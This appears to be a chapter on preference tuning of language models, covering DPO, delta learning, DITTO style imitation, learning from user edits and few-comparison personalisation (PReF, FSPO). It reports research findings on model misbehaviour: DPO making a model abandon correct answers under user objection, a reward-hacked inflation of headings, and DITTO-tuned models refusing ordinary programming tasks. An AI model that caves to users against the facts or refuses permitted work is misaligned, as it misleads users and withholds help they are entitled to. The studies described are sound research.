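No answer in the DPO data had more than three headings, yet the model learned to write 81. In one printed example, the number rose from 5 to 89, and the model made almost every word a separate bold heading. The model improved greatly if quality means the number of headings, but nobody would want to read the result.

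The pairs show that three headings are better than two, but not whether four are better than three or whether eighty are too many. A reward that rises with every extra heading fits the pairs perfectly, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the model follows that reward. Demonstrations also show how many headings to use. SFT came much closer to its targets of two and three headings, although it badly overshot its target of nine, perhaps because a few answers with far too many headings raised the average.

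A company could have the same problem with tone. If the warmer of two replies always wins, the assistant may end up gushing. The developer can prevent this by adding pairs in which an excessive answer loses to a moderate one. For example, if answers with four headings beat those with three and those with five, a reward that keeps rising with the number of headings no longer fits the data. The developer can also raise beta, train for less time, and count headings or exclamation marks in the model's new answers during training. Geng and colleagues didn't test these safeguards, but counting headings is easy and would have exposed their problem quickly.

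### Other differences the model learns

Two writers differ in more than quality, and preference tuning can pick up any consistent difference between them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much a single stylistic feature reveals. Suppose that the feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen model's answers and p_r of the rejected model's. Someone who looks only at this feature can then pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

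1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the model that writes the chosen answers uses bullet points in 90% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses them in 30%, bullet points alone are enough to identify the chosen answer 80% of the time. More pairs from the same two models don't help, because they reinforce the same shortcut. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen3 4B with Qwen3 0.6B, the larger model's answer was longer 82% of the time. With another pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated the chosen from the rejected answers to maths problems.

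Their results are much less encouraging than those of Geng and colleagues. They trained a 1B OLMo 2 model on answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, which raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When they replaced these with answers from one larger and one smaller model, the average fell by 0.1 points. Geng and colleagues had found that pairs from two small Qwen models worked as well as the original data for the 7B version of OLMo 2. The two studies used different students and different writers, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Many of the chosen answers in the newer study probably came from models much stronger than the student, which makes it a better test of relying on two fixed writers than of learning from weak answers.

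Using more writers helped somewhat. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, ranked only by benchmark score, three of the four students improved more than with a single pair of writers. The results were still well below those with judged data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a newer family of open models, combines pairs labelled by model size with pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and finds that the two kinds have complementary benefits.

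DPO on the Olmo 3 preference data also made the 7B model more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In almost half of the preference pairs, Qwen3 32B had written the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, and the 32B model abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels reduced it to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

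Reading the data would not have revealed the problem, because only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model wrongly giving in. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help. However, the full effect needed at least 75,000 pairs, so a developer with a few hundred has less reason to worry about such faint signals. Obvious signals, such as chosen answers that are always longer, are a greater concern at that scale.

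### What a developer can do with weak answers

Someone who can't supply excellent demonstrations can still use delta learning, which needs pairs in which one answer is reliably better than the other. These are often easier to produce than very good answers, because almost anyone can make an acceptable answer worse. Geng and colleagues suggest deliberately damaging existing answers or lightly editing a weak model's output, but leave both ideas to future work. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they changed "right" to "left" in correct answers about medical images.

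Labelling by model size works only if the larger model is better at what the developer wants. This is usually true of general ability, but a larger model is no closer to a particular company's tone of voice. Even for general ability, the labels can be poor. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found that in most pairs of answers to search and reasoning tasks, both final answers were wrong. Where only one was right, it came from the larger model in 84.5% to 89.1% of the search pairs, but in only about two thirds of the reasoning pairs. Pairs from one family of search models did not improve a stronger model.

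None of these experiments shows that a few hundred weak pairs are enough. Even the headings test used more than 16,000 examples, and the Tülu 3 comparison was cheap only because computers wrote and labelled everything. At 67 cents per human label, 100,000 comparisons would cost $67,000. A developer who has to label every pair herself saves little by using weak answers, although she may find them easier to obtain.

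### When the chosen answer becomes less probable too

To do better than both answers in a pair, a model has to write something that isn't in the data. Training may therefore move some probability away from the chosen answer as well as the rejected one (the likelihood displacement described earlier). This may do no harm when the chosen answer is weak, but it can make the model worse when the chosen answer is good. Geng and colleagues saw this when they paired answers from Qwen2.5 72B with answers from the 32B or 14B model. Both the chosen and rejected answers lost probability during training, and the student ended up worse than it started. They suspect that training made good behaviour less likely because both answers were much better than the student's own.

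As the earlier worked example showed, the DPO loss can fall while both answers become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* explains why this happens so often. A model uses the same parameters for both answers, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of answers the model represents similarly.

With one-word answers, training moves the model along the difference between the two words' internal vectors. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other largely cancels that meaning, and what remains can favour an unrelated or opposite word. Training a 1B model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes", among other words. Here the subtraction cancels what was right about both answers, whereas in delta learning it is useful because it can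 cancel errors that two teachers share.

Preference training meant to make a model safer can make it less safe. In one experiment, researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own answers. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the preferred one.

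*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a squeezing effect, in which DPO lowers the probability of most answers and concentrates the lost probability on the answer that was already most likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that answers made probable by SFT can become more probable during DPO even though nobody preferred them. A developer who runs DPO after a poor round of SFT may therefore strengthen behaviors she never checked.

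One remedy is to choose the pairs more carefully. *Unintentional Unalignment* scored how similarly the model represents the two answers in each pair and kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Counting how many words differ between the two answers did not identify the harmful pairs. A developer without access to the model's internal vectors can still remove pairs in which both answers do essentially the same thing, such as two refusals.

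Other remedies change the training method. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, propose SquaredPO, which gives each answer its own beta. If an answer's probability falls to half its original value, its beta doubles, which makes a further fall less likely. They trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of Reddit summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries after training to those it wrote before.

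| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen answers that became less probable in the first pass, 99.63% kept becoming less probable in every later pass with DPO, compared with only 4.21% with SquaredPO. SquaredPO therefore protects well against training for too long, but neither method improved the summaries much, and stopping DPO after one pass worked just as well. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings, so SquaredPO might do better with settings chosen for it.

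*Stable Preference Optimization* proposes another method, which made chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less so. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instead separately handles pairs whose two answers the model cannot easily distinguish. It also notes that displacement is a particular risk in maths, where only a few answers are correct and any probability moved away from them will probably go to wrong ones.

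If the developer would be happy for the model to write the chosen answers, she can run SFT on them first or add an SFT term, and check that they don't become much less probable during DPO. If the chosen answers are weak, an SFT term would pull the model towards them, much as SFT did in the UltraFeedback test. A fall in their probability is then not a problem in itself, and she will learn more from reading what the model writes in their place.

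## Imitating one writer from fewer than ten samples

Someone who wants a model to write emails in her own voice already has examples of exactly what she wants in her old emails, but she may be willing to supply only a few. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) proposed DITTO for such cases in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. The writer provides fewer than ten texts, which serve as the chosen answers, and the model writes the rejected ones. In 2024 this worked better than SFT or prompting, but prompting has improved a great deal since.

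### How seven texts become hundreds of pairs

DITTO starts with a short round of SFT on the writer's texts. Shaikh and colleagues stopped it when the average loss per token was about 1, so the model gave a typical token of her text a probability of about 37% (e⁻¹). With much more SFT, the model might recite the seven texts instead of writing like their author.

A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference model for the rest of the training. DITTO then repeats three steps:

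1. The current model writes ten answers to each prompt that the writer has answered. With seven prompts, this makes 70 answers.
2. DITTO pairs each of them with the writer's own answer to the same prompt and marks hers as the better one. This gives 70 new preference pairs.
3. DPO updates the model ten times, and the updated model writes the next 70 answers.

The main experiments used 40 updates, enough for four rounds and 280 model-written answers. Answers from earlier rounds stay in use, so DITTO ends up with a ranking:

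writer's texts > newest answers > older answers > oldest answers

A preference pair can use any two levels of this ranking, which puts the writer's text first, the model's newest answers second and its older answers last. In each batch of about 24 pairs, 70% compare the writer's text with the newest answers and 20% compare it with older ones, which helps to stop the model returning to faults it has already corrected. The remaining 10% compare a newer model answer with an older one. Without these, every pair would make the writer's few texts more probable relative to other text, which encourages the model to memorise them.

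Nobody checks the preference labels, which rest on two assumptions. The first, that the writer's own text sounds more like her than the model's does, is fairly safe. The second, that the model improves with every round, is less certain, and in the tests its win rate dipped slightly in the second round. However, only a tenth of the pairs depend on this assumption.

The extra pairs add information about how the model's writing differs from the writer's, which SFT never uses. Everything known about the writer herself still comes from seven texts.

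Shaikh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the trained model can do better than the demonstrations by the writer's own standards. Roughly, the ideal model's score minus the KL penalty has to be higher than the score of her texts, and the trained model has to end up closer to that ideal than to the reference model. The trained model can do better only if her texts fall short of what she wants, as a hurried email might.

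### Twenty authors and sixteen email writers

For the main test, Shaikh and colleagues used texts by ten journalists and by ten students writing about controversial topics. They trained a separate version of the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on seven texts by each author. GPT-4 then read a real text by the author and two generated ones, and picked which generated text sounded more like the author.

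The alternatives included SPIN, an earlier method that also treats the model's own answers as rejected but was designed for thousands of demonstrations. The table shows each method's percentage win rate against all the others.

| Model and method | Students | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no samples | 31.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4, samples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| Mistral 7B, no samples | 27.3 | 18.1 |
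| Mistral 7B, samples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |

DITTO's average win rate against six other methods was 77.1%. Two of those methods were given none of the author's writing, so the average overstates DITTO's lead over the other four. On the students' texts, its lead over GPT-4 prompted with writing samples was not statistically significant.

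DITTO was also more consistent across students than SFT. SFT's win rate ranged from 18% for one student to 86% for another, while DITTO's stayed between 58% and 82%. A person training a model on her own emails gets only one result, so consistency matters as much as the average win rate.

GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of style. When it chose between genuine texts by two students on the same topic, it identified the right author 82% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also ran a study with 16 people, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting. Each wrote two emails for each of two tasks, usually by editing a draft from GPT-4, and these four emails became the demonstrations. The participants then compared emails generated with different methods for two new tasks, without knowing which method had produced each email.

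| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, four emails in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, no samples or style instructions | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant. Each method appeared in 128 comparisons, but these covered only 32 of its emails, two for each participant.

One participant replaced a polite draft recommending the film *Inception* with a breathless complaint about not understanding *Tenet*. When asked to share a recipe, the model trained on this participant's emails wrote a chatty message about lentil bolognese, with doubts about how to spell it. GPT-4, with the same emails in its prompt, wrote in capitals and called its recipe "bomb-diggity", imitating the participant's informality but badly overdoing it.

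The participants also had trouble describing their own style. The prompts they wrote and refined did slightly worse than giving GPT-4 their four emails.

### Why the rejected answers have to be fresh

Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of DITTO one at a time to find out which mattered, testing each version on the students' texts. The full method won 70.1% of its comparisons. When the model wrote all its answers at the start, instead of writing new ones as training went on, the win rate fell to 57.3%, about what SFT alone achieved in the main test.

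This is probably because DPO gives a pair less weight the better the model already ranks it. Once the model ranks the writer's email well above one of its own early drafts, for example with a scaled margin of 4, the weight σ(−margin) falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The model may still have many other habits that she doesn't share, but training on the old drafts no longer changes it much, whereas new drafts contain the habits that remain.

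Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, use similar reasoning to choose pairs when a user has supplied only texts. Suppose that q scores how well an answer suits the user. Under some simplifying assumptions, the improvement from one DPO update is roughly proportional to

β × σ(−margin) × (q of the chosen answer − q of the rejected answer)

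A useful pair therefore has a large difference in quality that the model has not yet learned to recognise. Unlike DITTO, this method uses an external score to pick both answers from the model's own outputs, but it also generates new answers during training. It produced better imitations than standard versions of DPO.

Ziegler and colleagues didn't need new human judgements during training, but their reward model kept scoring GPT-2's latest text. Plain DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and doesn't score newly generated text.

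Leaving out the answers from earlier rounds also lowered DITTO's win rate, to 63.6%, and leaving out the comparisons between newer and older answers lowered it to 68.1%. Replacing the reference model with the latest version in every round, as SPIN does, lowered it the most, to 45.8%, probably because nothing then held the model near its starting point and it overfitted to the seven texts.

Adding demonstrations raised the win rate, but most of the gain came from the first three. Relative to using one text, the win rate was 5% higher with two, 12% higher with three, and 15% higher with all seven. Having the model generate ten answers per prompt instead of two brought a 21% improvement with no extra work for the writer. The style of the texts may matter more than their number, since DITTO's advantage over prompting tended to be larger for writers whose texts an AI judge rated as more alike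 (a correlation of 0.42).

### Four emails against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues compared demonstrations with preference labels. One of the researchers wrote four emails, two inviting lab mates to eat ice cream and two telling students that a seminar was cancelled, and then labelled 500 pairs of answers from Mistral. The team trained one model with DITTO on the four emails and others with DPO on up to 500 of the pairs.

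Five hundred labels did not improve the win rate against DITTO when the unmodified Mistral had written the answers. Labels did help when the answers came from a version already fine-tuned with SFT on the four emails, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO.

The emails suggest why preference pairs are more useful after SFT. One invitation promised "EYE SCREAM" and another ended "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone". Asked for the same invitation, a model that hasn't been fine-tuned will probably write two polite announcements. The researcher can pick the less stiff one, but the model learns nothing about puns or capital letters from that choice. Even 500 such pairs would only teach it which polite announcements the researcher dislikes least. After SFT on the emails, some of the model's answers start to resemble what the researcher wants, so choosing between them becomes informative.

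This is consistent with Geng and colleagues' success with weak answers. Their pairs differed in general quality, which they wanted to improve, while the two answers here hardly differed in the trait that mattered.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. One person, who was also an author of the paper, supplied all the labels, and each win rate came from only 20 test comparisons. Unlike DITTO's pairs, the labelled pairs also don't seem to have been renewed during training, and renewal alone made a 13-point difference in the earlier test. Labelling new answers from each improved model might therefore have needed fewer than 500 comparisons.

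Even so, the difference in effort is large. At ten seconds per label, 500 comparisons take 83 minutes, and most people can write four short emails in much less time. The result supports asking people to write something when they can, but it doesn't count against preference tuning, since DITTO itself trains with DPO. Someone who knows which stories she likes but couldn't write one can't provide demonstrations, so comparisons may be her only option.

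### What the model loses

A model trained to sound like one student can become worse at other tasks. Shaikh and colleagues tested one of their DITTO models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It solved 13% on the first attempt, while the original Mistral solved 31%. DITTO models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code."

The repair was simple because the specialised version was trained with LoRA, whose changes to the model can be switched off. For each new request, the original model was given the writer's texts and asked whether the specialised version should handle it. As a result, the original model handled all the programming problems, and the score returned to 31%.

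That was an easy test, since a programming problem looks very different from a student's opinion piece. Switching also can't help when one request needs both abilities, such as an email in the writer's voice that explains a calculation. Other training methods may prevent the forgetting. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model learned three simulated user preferences one after another, over 1,500 interactions, without catastrophic forgetting (the abrupt loss of things learned earlier).

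DITTO also takes longer than SFT, about 15 minutes for seven texts compared with two minutes, mostly because the model has to write so many answers. It probably also needs to start from an instruction-tuned model. When Shaikh and colleagues put the samples in the prompt of the base version of Mistral, its answers won only 9.4% of comparisons with DITTO's, and SFT on the base version won 10.4%. They didn't run DITTO on the base model, but they suspect that a handful of texts can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

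### Learning from the edits people make

Many people already produce demonstrations without meaning to, whenever they correct a model's draft before sending it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single edit provides three kinds of training data. The corrected text is a demonstration, and it forms a preference pair with the original draft. The amount of editing measures how bad the draft was, which could serve as a reward for reinforcement learning.

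Which use is best depends on how thoroughly people edit. Suppose that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability γ of turning it into the ideal answer. With a further assumption about how people edit, Misra and colleagues prove that

distance from edited answers to ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance from drafts to ideal

where distance measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. If γ is 0.3, the edited answers may still be 70% as far from the ideal as the drafts were. SFT learns to reproduce the edited answers, so however many edits it gets, it may never close the rest of the gap. DPO doesn't have this limit, because it learns from the direction of the change. But it can need a lot more data if the pairs cover too few of the answers the model might give.

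To test this, they used Qwen3 32B to simulate a user who edited summaries and emails written by Llama 3.1 8B to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as a question-and-answer format or a professional greeting. A thorough editor applied the whole list, while a partial editor applied only some of it each time. After training, a thorough editor corrected 200 new answers from each model. The table shows how much editing these answers needed relative to their length, so lower is better.

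| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Much as the theory predicts, SFT helped a lot with summaries when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. DPO did well on emails with either editor but did worse than no training on summaries with thorough edits. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, which may have contributed to the poor result even though Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetition. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss gave by far the best summaries but didn't help with partially edited emails.

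Since no method was best in every case, they also tried keeping all three trained models and gradually favouring the one whose output the user edited least. This was never the best option, but it was always close to the best.

Real people probably resemble the partial editor. *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 81 people edited AI drafts of personal letters and speeches until the drafts sounded like them. On an automatic measure of style, the edits closed only 24% of the gap between the draft and the person's unaided writing. People who edit a draft accept many phrases they would not have chosen themselves, and SFT on the result teaches the model to keep those phrases. A few texts they wrote from scratch would be better training data.

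The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Misra and colleagues used 10,000 edits for emails and 20,000 for summaries. A person who corrects ten drafts every working day would need about four years to produce 10,000 edits. A company whose staff share a house style can collect that many, but no single user can.

### Whether a prompt is now enough

DITTO soon lost its lead over prompting. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used authors from the same two collections to compare the DITTO-trained Mistral with newer models that had the author's texts in their prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO in 74.0% of comparisons for students and 86.5% for journalists. GPT-4o won 42.5% and 76.5%, respectively.

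The journalists' results are less trustworthy, because Claude beat DITTO 54% of the time even with no samples. Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included some of the articles. The comparison also uses a 7B model for DITTO and much larger models for prompting, so it doesn't show that prompting is better than DITTO on the same model. That hardly matters to a writer who can use the larger model but can't train it.

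Cho and colleagues then moved DITTO's trial and error into the prompt. The model attempts one of the writer's tasks, compares its attempt with the writer's text and explains how the style differs. The failed attempt and the explanation are added to the prompt for later tasks. With this method, the judge found Claude's imitations of students closer to their style than the students' own texts 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.5% when the prompt contained only samples. The figure for DITTO was 25.0%. Most of the improvement came from the explanations.

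In the earlier *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) also put stylistic differences into words. They had a large model compare its drafts with people's real texts and write rules describing the differences, then trained a small model to write such rules for the large model to follow on new tasks. Human judges preferred the results to text generated with writing samples in the prompt 73.4% of the time, and to text from a small model trained directly on people's writing 92.2% of the time. The directly trained model often made up important details. But the method used far more text than DITTO, including about 1,500 reviews per person in one of its three datasets.

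How well current models imitate a writer's style from a prompt alone depends on the kind of text. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples from each of 400 ordinary authors. A program trained to recognise authorship attributed at least 94% of the models' news articles and emails to the writer being imitated, but only 50–66% of the forum posts and 17–21% of the blog posts. The high scores partly reflect subject matter, because news articles the models wrote without any samples scored 93–94%. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

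Newer models do better on some tasks. Maier and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one unaided text by each of the 81 people and had them write the same letters and speeches. On the automatic measure, the models closed 71–75% of the gap to the person's own style, about three times as much as the people had closed by editing. The models' texts were closer to that style than the edited versions in almost 80% of cases. However, the measure correlated only weakly (0.24) with how much the participants thought a text sounded like them.

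*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) reports less impressive results with the same measure. Six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, tried to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, and most largely failed. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to succeed, but it copied phrases and whole sentences from the samples far more than human reviewers repeat themselves. Authors with consistent samples were easier to imitate, which fits the pattern Shaikh and colleagues saw with DITTO.

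The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if its similarity to the author's text was above about 0.74. In Maier and colleagues' data, two genuine texts by the same person had an average similarity of only 0.70, so many people's own writing would have missed that threshold. The letters were much shorter than the reviews, so they probably contained less evidence of each writer's style.

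Training can still achieve more than prompting when there is a lot of text, but few people who want help with their email have written that much. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred passages from a ChatGPT model fine-tuned on an author's complete works over imitations by expert human writers. AI detectors flagged 3% of the fine-tuned model's passages, compared with 97% of those from a prompted model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same reversal, with experts strongly preferring human writing until the model was fine-tuned.

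A few hundred paragraphs may not be enough for SFT to capture a writer's style. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) used 414 paragraphs from scientific papers to train small models to turn AI-edited paragraphs back into one researcher's own prose. AI judges rated the results 22% less AI-like than the edited versions, but measures of personal style hardly changed. This is a hard case because co-authored scientific papers may not contain much personal style to recover.

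For a writer with fewer than ten samples, it now makes sense to start by putting them in a strong model's prompt and checking the output for copied sentences. DITTO may still be useful if she wants to keep her emails on her own computer and can run only a small model. Cho and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini couldn't make use of failed attempts in their prompts and kept imitating them. DITTO puts similar failed attempts into the training data instead, and it did much better on Mistral 7B than putting samples in the prompt.

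## Fitting a model to one person with about fifteen comparisons

A user with no texts of her own to imitate can still compare answers. A dozen or so comparisons are far too few to train a reward model from scratch, but they can be enough to place her among people whose tastes a system has already learned. PReF and FSPO, two systems from 2025, do this with 15 and 9 comparisons per person, respectively. In small studies, real people preferred each system's answers to an unpersonalised model's about two thirds of the time. But PReF first needed thousands of simulated preferences, and FSPO hundreds of thousands. A later test on real people's recorded choices also found that personalisation helped very little.

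### One person's taste as a weighted sum

PReF comes from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. It keeps the Bradley–Terry model but gives each user her own reward:

r(x, y) = λ₁ φ₁(x, y) + λ₂ φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y)

The base functions φ₁ to φ_J each score some quality of an answer. They are the same for everyone, and only the weights λ₁ to λ_J vary from user to user. Weights can be negative, so a single function that measures formality can serve both people who like formal answers and people who dislike them.

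As before, the chance that she prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the gap between their rewards. If d₁ is the difference between the two answers' scores on the first base function, d₂ the difference on the second, and so on, then

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ( λ₁ d₁ + λ₂ d₂ + … + λ_J d_J )

Suppose there are two base functions, one for detail and one for formality. A user with weights of 1 and −0.5 likes detail and mildly dislikes formality. Answer 1 scores 0.8 higher than answer 2 on detail and 0.4 higher on formality. The gap in reward is 1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so she should pick answer 1 about 65% of the time. Someone who prefers brevity might have weights of −1 and −0.5. For him the gap is −1.0, so he should pick answer 1 about 27% of the time.

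PReF learns the base functions from data, so nobody has to name the qualities in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the functions on simulated users, then asked GPT-4 to describe what the functions measured. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match traits the researchers had given the users.

### Learning the base functions from many users

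The users' choices can be arranged in a large table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A cell contains 1 if the user preferred the first answer and 0 if she preferred the second. If the weighted sum describes people's tastes well, the large table can be accounted for by two much smaller tables, with each user's weights in one and each pair's score differences in the other. With 84 users, 100 pairs and eight base functions, the smaller tables contain 672 weights and 800 score differences, while the large table contains 8,400 choices.

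Finding both small tables at once is difficult because the weights multiply the scores. Training can settle on one of many poor solutions, and the results varied a lot when it started from random values. PReF therefore starts with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find two small tables whose product is close to a large one. It then trains a small language model to predict the score differences from the text, so it can also score new answers. Finally, it adjusts this model and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Doubling every score and halving every weight would leave the predictions unchanged, so PReF penalizes large weights to fix the scale.

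This procedure needs many people to judge the same pairs, and few public datasets provide that. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from around the world talked to language models and recorded which answers they preferred, but they all asked different questions. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play the participants, based on the participants' descriptions of themselves, and collected about 110,000 simulated preferences. For their other dataset, Attributes, GPT-4o played 84 invented users with two traits each, such as "concise" and "humorous", and judged the same 100 pairs in each role.

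On the PRISM data, results levelled off at about six base functions when each new user had answered 40 questions. More functions can capture finer differences in taste, but they also require estimating more weights from the same answers.

### Fitting the weights and choosing the questions

For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only her weights are unknown. PReF finds them with ordinary logistic regression, looking for the weights that make her choices most probable, again with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, after a single answer, increasing the weights could always make that choice more probable. The problem has only one best solution, which a computer finds almost immediately.

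The choice of questions matters too. If two answers differ only in length, her choice reveals nothing about her sense of humour. PReF keeps track of what it already knows in a matrix H:

H = sum over past questions of p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

Here d is the list of score differences for a past question, p is the current estimated probability that she would choose the first answer, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights (not the beta in DPO). The next question should be the one with the largest dᵀ H⁻¹ d, which is high when the answers differ in ways that earlier questions have not covered.

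For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the only question so far had answers that differed by 1 on the first function and not at all on the second. If p is 0.5, the entries of H for the two functions are 0.35 and 0.1. Another question like the first would have a value of 1/0.35, or about 2.9, and a question about the second function would have a value of 1/0.1, or 10, so PReF asks about the second function next. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so a question with a predictable answer adds little to H.

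In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each user on that user's answers alone. Each of these models needed over 500 comparisons to perform well, about 25 times as many as PReF.

PReF doesn't retrain the language model for each user. Instead, the system can have the model write many answers and pick the one with the highest reward for that user, or it can use the reward to guide the model as it writes. It only has to store a handful of weights per user.

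### Twenty-eight volunteers

To test PReF on real people, Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and showed each one 30 questions, each with two answers. PReF selected the first 15 questions and used the volunteer's choices to estimate her weights. The other 15 were picked at random and tested the result, though the volunteers didn't know this. For these, one answer was GPT-4o's usual one and the other was a personalised revision of it. The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they had it write many revisions with random combinations of traits and used the one with the highest predicted reward.

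The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The base functions came from the 84 simulated users in Attributes, so a simulated pool can evidently be useful for real people. But the volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, so they were not representative of the public. Some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the few traits in Attributes may not have included any that mattered to the indifferent volunteers.

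The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from personalization. If most scientists like concise answers, a concise revision could beat GPT-4o's usual answer for nearly all of them, whatever their 15 choices were. Comparing the revision picked for each volunteer with one picked for someone else would have settled this.

In another test, PReF did better than people's own instructions. Each PRISM participant had written a prompt describing how a model should behave. Answers generated with that prompt beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's won 76.7% after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. This fits the earlier email study, in which people had trouble describing their own style. However, the judge was a model simulating the participant, much like the one that supplied PReF's training data, and this similarity probably favoured PReF.

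Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with two earlier methods that share data between users. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a neural network to compress a user's comparisons into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Pluralistic alignment (PAL) represents each user as a point in a space and rewards answers that lie close to it. The table gives their scores on the simulated users in Attributes. The paper calls these scores win rates in one place and a measure of how well the reward model predicts choices in another, but the ranking is clear either way.

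| Method | 5 comparisons | 10 comparisons | 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77 | 83 | 85 |
| VPL | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| PAL | 56 | 59 | 61 |

### Putting the comparisons in the prompt

Few-shot preference optimization, or FSPO (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), puts the user's comparisons in the prompt, followed by her new question, and trains a model to make good use of them. It has no base functions or weights. A model without this training gets some benefit from such a prompt, but not much. With a simulated user's comparisons in its prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B beat the same model without them 63.2% of the time.

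At each training step, FSPO picks a simulated user, puts a few of her comparisons in the prompt, and trains the model on another of her comparisons that the prompt leaves out. The loss is

FSPO loss = ( margin − 1/(2β) )²

The margin is the same difference between log-ratios as in DPO, except that both models' inputs also include the user's comparisons. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens. This squared loss, taken from a related method called IPO, instead sets a target for the margin, which is 100 at the paper's recommended beta of 0.005. The choice of loss makes little difference, since FSPO won 82.6% of comparisons with the squared loss and 81.3% with the DPO loss.

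The same question can come up for many simulated users, and one may choose the answer that another rejected. A model that ignored the comparisons in its prompt would get many of these cases wrong, so training pushes it to use them. Researchers call this meta-learning because the model learns from many users how to learn about a new one.

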